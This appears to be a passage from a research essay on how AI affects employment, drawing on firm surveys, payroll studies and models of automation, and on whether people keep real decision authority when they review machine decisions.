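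Denmark's official survey found faster growth, from 15% of firms in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who reported active use at 69% of firms. These surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover, so the gap between 18% and 69% is weak evidence of national differences.

None of these figures measures how much work machines do. They also leave out older software, such as the programs that executed trades in 2010, so they understate automation. But the prediction for 2020 could be right only if the surveys missed most of the economy's work. Even in the winter of 2025–26, two-thirds of the American firms that used AI mainly used it to augment tasks.

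The same finding makes it too early to judge whether work outside software has moved from doing tasks to checking them. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) reports that text analysis and text generation are the leading uses of AI in firms. Both produce drafts or summaries that somebody could check, but this doesn't show that anybody does. OECD's *AI and work* compared European and international surveys from about 2011 to 2024 and found less manual work, more problem-solving and more teamwork, and it suggests that AI may have played some role. But those categories don't separate writing a report from reviewing one, so they can't show the change that post-editors describe.

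### What employers report

In 2026, the OECD surveyed over 22,000 workers in 13 countries and over 8,000 employers in 11 of them. The 2022 round covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries, so the two rounds do not give a trend for the whole economy.

Among employers that used AI, 39% had added staff over the past year and 11% had cut staff, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). Among other employers, 12% had cut staff. Growing firms may be readier to buy new technology, so these figures do not show that AI protects jobs. When firms whose headcount had changed were asked what part AI had played, few called it the main reason for cuts.

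Of the firms that did link cuts to AI, 69% paused recruitment and 59% dismissed staff, including 31% that did both. Just under half said that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. OECD's *The employment impact of AI* accordingly finds no widespread displacement but a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers.

Workers were more worried than their employers. Some 16% of workers seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year, while 8% knew of AI-related cuts where they worked. Of the employers already using AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on their headcount over the same period.

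Employers' forecasts have also been unreliable, at least over a year. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In the next, 14% said it had. Yet Stanford University's 2026 AI Index again found a third of organisations expecting cuts within a year, CIO Dive reported. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity in three years. Executives still expected AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

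### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

Broady and colleagues examined official US employment and pay figures from 2019 to 2024 for 38 of the occupations in which AI seems most applicable. Other researchers had identified these occupations from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Employment in the 38 occupations grew by 4.05%, from nearly 8.3 million to 8.62 million. In the 35 occupations where AI seemed least applicable, it fell by 1.3%.

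This is good evidence against a broad collapse before 2025, but weak evidence about AI's effect. The period includes the pandemic, which hit manual and in-person work hardest, and ends before the recent growth in AI-written code. Employment in the highly exposed group fell slightly in 2024, from a peak of 8.66 million. None of the paper's occupational tables includes software developers.

Average pay in the exposed group rose by 21.7%, but American consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same years, so the group's purchasing power hardly changed. Average pay in the least exposed group rose by about 25%.

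Broady and colleagues also checked a 2017 forecast by Frey and Osborne, who estimated each occupation's probability of automation and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. The table gives some of the results.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, estimated in 2017 | Change in jobs, 2019–24 | Change in pay, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% | +22% |
| Brokerage clerks | 98% | −16% | +23% |
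| Roofers | 90% | +5% | +25% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% | +20% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% | +22% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −7% | +22% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | −9% | +14% |

Translators, who had the lowest risk score in the table, lost more jobs than customer service representatives, and their pay lagged well behind prices. Telemarketers lost half their jobs, but their pay almost kept up with prices. If falling pay were a dependable early sign, telemarketers, proofreaders and brokerage clerks would have shown it too. Their pay may have fallen before 2019, but pay in the remaining jobs can also rise because employers cut the worst-paid workers first.

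Danish records provide a better test because they identify the firms that adopted AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, combines the official survey of firms' technology use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. It estimates each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measures how far employment departed from that trend. Employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further below trend than at similar firms that reported no use. The gap was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025.

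Wages did not respond. The adopters hired fewer people but did not dismiss more, and their workforces grew older. Employment fell to about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7% below trend in other occupations. So headcount moved before wages, the opposite of what happened in translation.

The entire decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Larger adopters kept their headcount on trend but shifted jobs away from exposed occupations. This seems to conflict with the OECD's finding of greater risk at large employers. Part of the explanation may be that a firm with 10,000 staff is more likely than a firm with 20 to have cut at least one job because of AI.

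Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to employ fewer people. Two years is also a short time for estimating a firm's path, especially during the recovery from the pandemic.

### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The most closely watched American evidence comes from payroll records kept by ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used these records to look for early effects of AI on employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab extended the work in June 2026 with *AI Economic Indicators*, which it updates monthly. The project tracks young workers in AI-exposed occupations as a sentinel for everyone else.

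The June update follows the same 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. In November 2022 they employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the researchers could identify. The researchers sorted more than 730 occupations into five ranked groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Using the same firms avoids false trends from firms that change their payroll provider. But it leaves out new firms, which may be hiring some of the people that established firms no longer want. The sample also does not represent the American labour market.

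| Average yearly change in employment since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

At these rates, by April 2026 young workers' employment had fallen by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 7% in the least exposed. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. If about 38% of them worked in the most exposed group, as the later figures for men and women suggest, the jobs lost there came to roughly 0.3% of all the jobs in the sample:

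0.074 × 0.38 × 0.12 = 0.003

A loss of that size could easily disappear in national totals, which is a good argument for watching this group separately.

The researchers also compared occupations by how people in them use Claude, Anthropic's AI. Anthropic classifies a use as automation if the person hands over the whole task and as augmentation if the person and Claude work on it together. Among young workers, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations with a higher share of automation, but employment had no clear relationship with the share of augmentation. This is the most direct link in these data between delegation and displacement, though the usage data cover only one AI company's customers.

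Not all early cases suggested that the youngest workers would suffer most. Brynjolfsson's earlier study of support agents found that an AI adviser helped novices most, which could have made them more attractive to hire. When AT&T mechanised its exchanges, existing operators did worse than the young women who came after them, because the younger women found other work. The payroll study counts young people's jobs in exposed occupations but does not follow the people who would have taken those jobs, so some of them may also be doing well elsewhere.

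### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that the gap remains when they control for the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and for remote work, which had changed how companies train beginners. It also remains when they exclude the technology industry. Lambert and Schindler, in a 2026 paper summarised by Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also found that junior hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but they could explain the fall by those jobs' exposure to remote work. Both results could be correct because the first paper measures the number of young people employed, while the second measures the junior share of new hires.

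The timing is a more serious problem, because the decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms used AI. Brynjolfsson and co-authors accepted part of this objection in February 2026. With their broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other factors probably explain the earlier losses, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The monthly figures lack these controls and show only a correlation.

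The October update also shows that since November 2022, young women's employment has fallen by 4.5% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed. Over the past year, it fell in both, by 5.4% and 3.6% respectively. The difference in growth rates therefore shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 1.8, while for young men it shrank only from 5.2 to 4.2. Because young women have begun losing jobs even in work that AI hardly touches, something besides AI must be reducing their employment.

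Studies comparing firms have produced different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment dropped sharply in American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Bonin and colleagues, also studying Denmark, used firms' reports of actual use and did find a connection, and a sharper decline among young graduates. Actual use may matter more than encouragement, since staff often use chatbots without being asked.

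Several studies of total American employment, including work by the Budget Lab at Yale, found little or no relationship with AI exposure. That is compatible with a gap confined to a small group of young workers. The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reports that speakers at a conference in Ireland disputed the age pattern, saying young and older workers had been hit about equally. At the same event, Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, said hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had adopted AI most effectively.

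AI probably accounts for some of the gap since 2024, but nobody has established how much. Bonin and colleagues offer a rough guide for whole industries. They found that Danish industries more exposed to AI lost more jobs, but firms that adopted AI accounted for only about a quarter of the difference. The rest arose because those industries contained more shrinking firms of every kind.

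## Why the first sectors to automate may be unrepresentative

An early sector can correctly show the direction of change elsewhere and still mislead about its speed. Machines did not enter trading and translation at random. They went where the work suited them, and other work may suit them less, much as the women who used India's big public hospitals had more HIV than other adults. This selection argument has three premises:

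1. Sectors automate early mainly because they have traits that make their work easy to automate.
2. Those traits are rarer in the rest of the economy.
3. The traits affect how fast and how far machines spread within a sector, as well as which sector they enter first.

If all three hold, other sectors will automate more slowly and less completely than the early ones. If the traits affected only the order in which sectors automate, the others would start later but then automate just as fast.

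### Six traits of early sectors

Software can only do work whose inputs and outputs are data. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used AI models to assess almost 18,000 tasks from a US catalogue of occupations. They excluded 43.9% of the tasks, such as laying stone and washing dishes, because these require a body. They scored the rest on how easily an AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system practises and is rewarded for success. On a scale from 0 to 100, with the excluded tasks counted as zero, computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56 and construction occupations averaged 8.

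Machines also need examples to learn from. The four early sectors produced them in the course of business: exchanges recorded trades, EU translators filled a database, moderators labelled the posts they removed, and support agents left transcripts. Much other work leaves no such record. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores tasks partly on how much data exists about them and how much they depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words.

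Cheap output is worth little if an expert has to spend hours checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore models the cost of producing work separately from the cost of verifying it. Abundant computing power lowers the cost of production, but verification depends on scarce human time. Among the digital tasks that Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored, the two weakest features were ease of verification and consistency from case to case.

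A system can learn by trial and error when its mistakes are small and reversible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because practising on real roads can hurt people.

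Work is also easier to automate when the tasks that suit a machine are easy to separate from the rest. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that a machine takes over a run of neighbouring steps more easily than scattered ones, because a person then has to check only the final result. Preparing a lecture includes such a run, whereas in tutoring the steps that suit a machine alternate with a student's questions. In a comparison of 872 American occupations, people used AI for fewer tasks where the suitable ones were more scattered, even when the share of suitable tasks was similar. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers used a language model to guess the order of the tasks and their data on AI use came only from conversations with Claude. The link was also unclear under a stricter definition of suitable tasks.

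Workers and the law can also hinder automation. Freelance translators and support agents, many of whom leave within a year, had little power to resist it, while licensing may help protect radiologists.

The table gives rough judgements of how far each early sector had these traits.

| Trait | Trading | Translation | Content moderation | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital inputs and outputs | Yes, once markets went electronic | Yes, for written text | Yes | Mostly |
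| Abundant training data | Yes | Yes, in major languages | Yes | Yes |
| Quick, cheap checking | Yes, for carrying out orders | No | For nudity more than bullying | Partly |
| Small, reversible errors | No | Not in legal texts | For most removals | Mostly |
| Separable tasks | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | For simple queries |
| Weak licensing or bargaining power | No, but new rules favoured machines | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

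None of the four sectors fully has all six traits. Trading errors are hard to reverse. After the 2010 flash crash, for example, exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades. Translations take a lot of effort to check, which may be why so many of the remaining translators do post-editing. All four sectors share only two of the traits, digital form and plentiful data.

*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) proposes that some traits work as thresholds. Data and separable tasks must reach a minimum level, and heavy dependence on context can block automation even when everything else is favourable. If so, Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index scores some jobs too high, because it averages eight features, so a good score on one can offset a bad score on another.

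A list of traits drawn up after certain sectors have automated will fit those sectors. A fairer test is to look for work that has the traits but has not been automated. The work of air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators is a candidate, since Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that it has verifiable outcomes and immediate feedback. But mistakes in both jobs can kill people, and both require a licence, so these cases are also compatible with the argument.

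### An invented example

Suppose an economy has ten sectors, and an observer records the year in which machines first do half the work in each. In this invented example, sector A reaches that point in 2010 and sector B in 2013, so the observer predicts that another sector will follow every three years.

| Sector | Predicted from A and B | Actual | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2010 | – |
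| B | – | 2013 | – |
| C | 2016 | 2018 | 2 |
| D | 2019 | 2022 | 3 |
| E | 2022 | 2029 | 7 |
| F | 2025 | 2035 | 10 |
| G | 2028 | 2044 | 16 |
| H | 2031 | 2052 | 21 |
| I | 2034 | 2066 | 32 |
| J | 2037 | 2081 | 44 |

The eight predictions are too early by an average of 17 years. In 2037, when the observer expects machines to do half of the work in all ten sectors, they do that much in only six. Yet someone who tested the method in 2022 would have found errors of only two and three years, and might have trusted it just before it failed. The next sectors to automate tend to resemble the first ones, so accurate early forecasts are weak evidence that forecasts for the last sectors will be accurate.

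The widening gaps are an assumption, of course. The example shows what happens if the selection argument is right, not that it is.

### One hard task

Rare traits would matter less if a firm could automate the easy tasks in a process and do without the rest. Often it can't. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around such cases. Each task has a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that it preserves on average. The qualities multiply, so expected output is proportional to:

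q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a product needs ten tasks and people do each with a quality of 0.95. The product keeps 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its full value. If a machine did nine tasks perfectly and the tenth with a quality of 0.5, the product would keep 50%. If a person did the tenth task instead, it would keep 95%. The firm therefore automates nine of the ten tasks but still needs a person for the tenth.

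In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model of wage differences between countries to automation. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better, as bank tellers did more selling once cash machines handled the cash. The worker's income can also rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up the automation risk of separate tasks overstate displacement.

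Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that more of one task cannot fully make up for too little of another. Economists measure how easily it can with the elasticity of substitution, and weak links have an elasticity below one. With ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of one half, total output is:

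Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

If a machine makes the output of one task unlimited, total output rises by only 11%. It doubles if the output of five tasks is unlimited, and increases tenfold if the output of nine is. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the least similar to the work of a sector that automates early.

In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Even if the whole economy instead behaves like the computer sector, where automation has been unusually fast, growth doesn't explode until about 2060. These results depend on estimates of when past tasks were automated, which Jones and Tonetti got by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

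Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% by 2040 rather than 13%. Weak links also delay harm less than they delay growth. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that damage to a single link can be very harmful, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system.

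### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits. Electricity, one of their precedents, hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

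Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

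In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a similar point with newer figures in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap exists because people still have to decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. Because software development has few regulatory barriers, they expect most other professions to be even better protected from mass layoffs.

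This treats an early sector as an upper limit on change elsewhere, which is a sensible use of an unrepresentative case. But the 30% figure is a crude measure because a release may contain one small correction or months of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of the points about slow adoption but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use them to play down AI's impact.

### One model for many sectors

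The best reply to the selection argument is that earlier automation used tools built for one sector, whereas one general model now serves many. A program that splits up share orders can't translate a contract. Each sector had to wait for its own tool, so success in one was weak evidence about the next. A language model can translate, review posts, answer customers and write code. If it settles refund claims well, it can probably settle simple insurance claims too.

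Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They describe computing as a "ladder of generality", where each step reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new, and say language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. They don't think the same has happened where errors have serious consequences and developers cannot easily simulate the work.

General models have also changed which jobs look easiest to automate. Schaal's scores, which are meant to measure what AI could eventually do, tend to be lower for jobs that three indices from before the spread of language models rated as more exposed. The rise of trading programs before 2010 is therefore weak evidence of what a language model will do in an insurance office, and a customer service assistant that uses such a model is considerably better evidence.

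Change may also come suddenly. Demirer and colleagues describe AI's abilities as broad but uneven, so small improvements may make no difference until one allows a machine to complete a longer run of steps. The firm then reorganises the work all at once. Since many firms use similar models, several sectors could reach that point together. In the invented example, if a general model took sectors E to J past the halfway mark in 2030, the observer's prediction would be eight years too early for E and seven years too late for J.

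Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) offer a compromise between the two views in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, data from one task can help automate others, which affects the pace of automation in the short run. But even if machines eventually take over every task, they take over the last ones slowly.

The reply is weakest on checking and irreversible errors. A general model saves a firm the cost of building its own tool, but someone still has to check the work. Also, if the same model reaches every sector at about the same time, the early sectors become more representative but give less warning about the others.

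### Early sectors held back by law or custom

Early sectors can also understate how far automation will go elsewhere. Rules keep people involved in moderation appeals, some court translations and some customer service, and some older Indian investors still prefer to phone a dealer. Machines therefore do a smaller share of the work in these sectors than the software would allow, and they could do more where no such rules or preferences apply.

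Institutions can also keep a suitable sector from automating at all. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. A sector like this could appear safe from automation for decades, more because of its institutions than because of the limits of machines, and then change quickly after a reform.

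### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could date each sector from when a usable tool first existed, then measure the lag until machines did half of the work. If the selection argument is right, the lag should be longer in sectors that lack more of the six traits, even when they all use the same general model. If the general-model reply is right, lags should be much shorter for language models than for earlier tools, including in work where mistakes are serious or checking takes a lot of time or money.

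Predictions would be more convincing than any explanation of past cases. Tomei and Klein Teeselink rank payroll clerks, order clerks and travel agents among the occupations that AI could most easily learn, and call for comparing the ranking with actual adoption. For digital tasks, their ranking correlates at best moderately with a widely used index of exposure to language models, and not at all with some versions of that index. The ranking and the index therefore can't both be good guides to the order in which jobs will automate.

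In software, the number of useful products matters more than the amount of code. The rapid rise in AI's share of Google's new code fits the view that general models spread fast, while the modest rise in releases fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If releases started to catch up with code, human decisions would be holding the process back less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think this capability is necessary but not always sufficient. If licensed professions where errors have serious consequences changed within a year or two of an agent becoming this capable, that would be strong evidence against slow diffusion. The selection argument would look much stronger if those professions had changed little after ten years.

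## Losing jobs and losing decision authority

Most of the evidence from the early sectors counts jobs or output, which can change without any change in who decides.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone with formal authority, the right to decide, can lack real authority over the outcome. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it.

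In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first, and each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one that is best for her. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the suggestion will probably do her some good. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could overrule him at any time. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect:

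E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the value she gets from the best project, E is the chance that she is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is informed. α is the average fraction of B that she gets from the project the subordinate prefers.

A person who reviews a machine's decisions is in the boss's position. Suppose the machine always has a suggestion (e = 1), worth on average 90% of the best choice (α = 0.9). A reviewer with time to understand 5% of the cases gets 90.5% of the possible value, and one who understands half of them gets 95%. If α rises to 0.99, the figures become 99.05% and 99.5%, so the gain from ten times as much checking falls from 4.5 percentage points to 0.45. Because reviewers gain less from checking a better machine, real authority can pass to it without anyone being careless.

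Aghion and Tirole add that overloaded or hurried bosses lose control because they cannot learn enough about each proposal. Many content moderators, for example, have only seconds to judge a post, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). The review also describes two causes of deference that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out. People tend to trust an answer because a machine produced it (automation bias), and they may fear the consequences of overruling a machine that turns out to be right.

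### Jobs lost against authority lost

The table sorts eight cases by what happened to jobs and by who now decides individual cases.

| | People decide most cases | Machines decide, or people mostly approve |
|---|---|---|
| Few known job losses | Radiology; most customer service | Carrying out share orders; Polish job centres |
| Clear job losses | Telephone exchanges; European Commission translation | TikTok moderation; commercial post-editing |

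Radiologists have kept their jobs and still do much more than read scans, but they may have less authority over decisions than they appear to. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

In customer service, few managers report cutting agents because of AI, and support agents with an AI adviser followed fewer than half of its suggestions. Klarna, which let its AI assistant handle most chats, is closer to the opposite case, in which people lose both jobs and decision authority.

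Programs choose the time, price and venue of most small share orders, but reliable counts of traders are hard to find. People still choose much of what to buy and sell, so trading would move to the left-hand column if the table were about investment decisions.

Mechanical switches eliminated most telephone operators' jobs but took almost no authority from anyone, because callers had always chosen whom to ring. The European Commission's translation department has lost about 23% of its staff since 2013, but its translators still choose whether to use a machine's draft and are responsible for the wording of EU laws. It would be wrong to classify the department as losing jobs but keeping authority if its translators accepted nearly all of the machine's wording, and page counts don't measure how much they accept.

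TikTok has far fewer EU moderators than two years ago, and automated systems now make 94% of its removals there. Commercial translators have lost work, and those who post-edit machine translations earn nothing extra for changing the text. Translators' placement in the right-hand column is the least certain because it is based on that incentive and on their own accounts.

Polish job centres, though not an early-automating sector, are a clear example of workers keeping their jobs but mostly approving a program's decisions. From 2014, a program used 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person to sort them into one of three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. It put about 30% in the third group, to which job centres offered little. Clerks could override the program, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1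 in 100 cases. They lacked time and worried about repercussions from supervisors. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In other offices, clerks used the program's result as only one part of their assessment.

Although the clerks lost authority, the institutions above them did not. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the program used, and the government decided to scrap the program.

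At least one case fits each combination of losing or keeping jobs and losing or keeping decision authority, so a fall in jobs is not a reliable sign of lost authority. Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how often the two go together.

### A reviewer who changes almost nothing

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions. People review a random 500 of them and change 10. Review has then altered 0.1% of outcomes:

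10 / 10,000 = 0.001

The reviewers may have changed so few decisions because the machine is accurate or because they are not paying attention. The table shows how either cause can produce the same record.

| | Accurate machine | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors among the 500 reviewed | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 10 | 10 |
| Machine errors among all 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
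| Errors left uncorrected | 190 | 1,990 |
| Outcomes altered by review | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even perfect reviewers leave 190 errors in place, because they see only one decision in twenty. They can have more influence if somebody uses their findings to correct or stop the machine.

Real figures are just as ambiguous. EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a program that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, and they may have been right to do so. There is more evidence from Poland, where clerks accepted 99% of the results of the sorting, but 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that it was useless in their daily work. It is hard to believe that the clerks accepted the results because they agreed with them.

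Planting known errors among the cases would distinguish between the two explanations. If the reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, they are attentive, and the 10 changes they made to real cases probably cover nearly all the real errors. If they catch only five, they are missing about nine errors in ten, and the machine's true error rate is closer to 20% than 2%. Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since catching five is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

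Some security services already do this. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends such methods partly to keep people alert, since they become less vigilant when they rarely see an error.

Planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewers will look better than they are. The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes the same test for people who oversee AI. A commenter replied that the test would probably catch many failures, mostly of the expected kinds, but would miss institutional problems, such as staff who notice an error but don't act on it for fear of liability.

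Another test is to have a second person judge the same 500 cases without seeing the machine's answers or the first reviewer's. If the second person disagrees with the machine about 10 times, the machine is probably accurate, but if they disagree 100 times, the first reviewer was probably letting errors through. Because people also disagree with each other, especially about whether a remark is bullying, for example, a third person should judge the cases blind too, to show how much disagreement is normal. The test would still miss mistakes that the machine learned from people and that the second reviewer also makes.

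Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for rubber-stamping. It also suggests asking reviewers to explain their agreements as well as their disagreements, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. Most organisations would find the audits easiest, since they don't change the reviewer's work.

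Experiments suggest that inattentive or deferential review is common enough to test for. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave AI recommendations on hiring and lending to some of the 1,400 professionals in its study. One AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not. EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so their approval was not evidence that a decision was fair.

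### Weighting decisions by their consequences

A low rate of intervention can be compatible with real authority if people step in where it matters. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who earn a reputation for leaving minor matters alone and intervening only in important ones. If each of the 10 decisions that reviewers changed mattered 100 times as much as any other decision, review affected 9% of what was at stake, not 0.1%:

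10 × 100 / (10 × 100 + 9,990) = 0.09

The machine's share can change just as much. Suppose a company receives 10,000 refund claims. Its software settles 9,500 of them, worth $20 each on average, and people settle the other 500, worth $1,000 each. The machine decides 95% of the claims but only 28% of the money:

190,000 / (190,000 + 500,000) = 0.28

Financial decisions can be weighted by the amount of money involved, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a spam link with a political speech. One alternative is to calculate how many times more the average human decision would have to matter than the average machine decision for people to hold half of the total weight. Readers can then judge whether people still hold most of the authority. For TikTok's EU removals, the average human decision would have to matter about 16 times as much. For the European Commission's translations, a page from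 its translation department would have to matter about 356 times as much as a page from eTranslation, which is plausible for a page of EU law but much less so for a routine letter.

Weighting decisions by consequence does not always increase the share attributed to people. Facebook, for example, automated 97% of its EU account closures and 81% of its post removals. Losing an account usually matters more to a user than losing a post, though many of the closed accounts were probably fake.

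The result also depends on whether we consider the consequences for the employer or for the applicants. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, points out that in the same recruitment process, a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another with a click because of a low machine score. Suppose 200 people apply and the manager seriously considers 20. A person made the decision that was important to the employer, which was whom to hire, but the machine score determined the outcome for the other 180 applicants.

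Employers may not realise when software alone is making their hiring decisions. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to an article on the legal directory Chambers. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the practice is.

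### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Reviewing individual cases does not cover decisions that groups, such as boards or parliaments, make together. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, address these in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

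In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if the group chooses whatever all the coalition's members prefer, even when everyone else disagrees. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if it lost any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are human and how many are AI.

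A committee that decides by majority vote gives a simple illustration:

| Members | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | All human |
| Three people, two AIs | 10 | 3 | One all human, nine mixed |
| Two people, three AIs | 10 | 3 | One all AI, nine mixed |
| One person | 1 | 1 | Human |

Replacing people with AIs doesn't change the number or size of the coalitions, so the change is visible only in who belongs to them. The people can still outvote two AIs, but three AIs can decide everything without a human vote.

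Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose collective control. Organisations can remove people from decisions (human disenfranchisement) or give AIs a role in the deciding group (AI enfranchisement). AI can also shape which options people get to consider (agenda control).

Agenda control is the hardest to detect. If an AI cuts forty proposals to three and five people vote on those three, the committee in the first row of the table looks entirely human. But its members cannot choose a proposal the AI dropped, even if all five would have preferred it. The model can represent this only if the analyst includes the discarded options, and few organisations are likely to keep a list of them.

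The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This alone does not show who has lost decision authority, because a committee of people who must all agree also has only one minimal coalition. The warning therefore depends on who or what is in the coalition.

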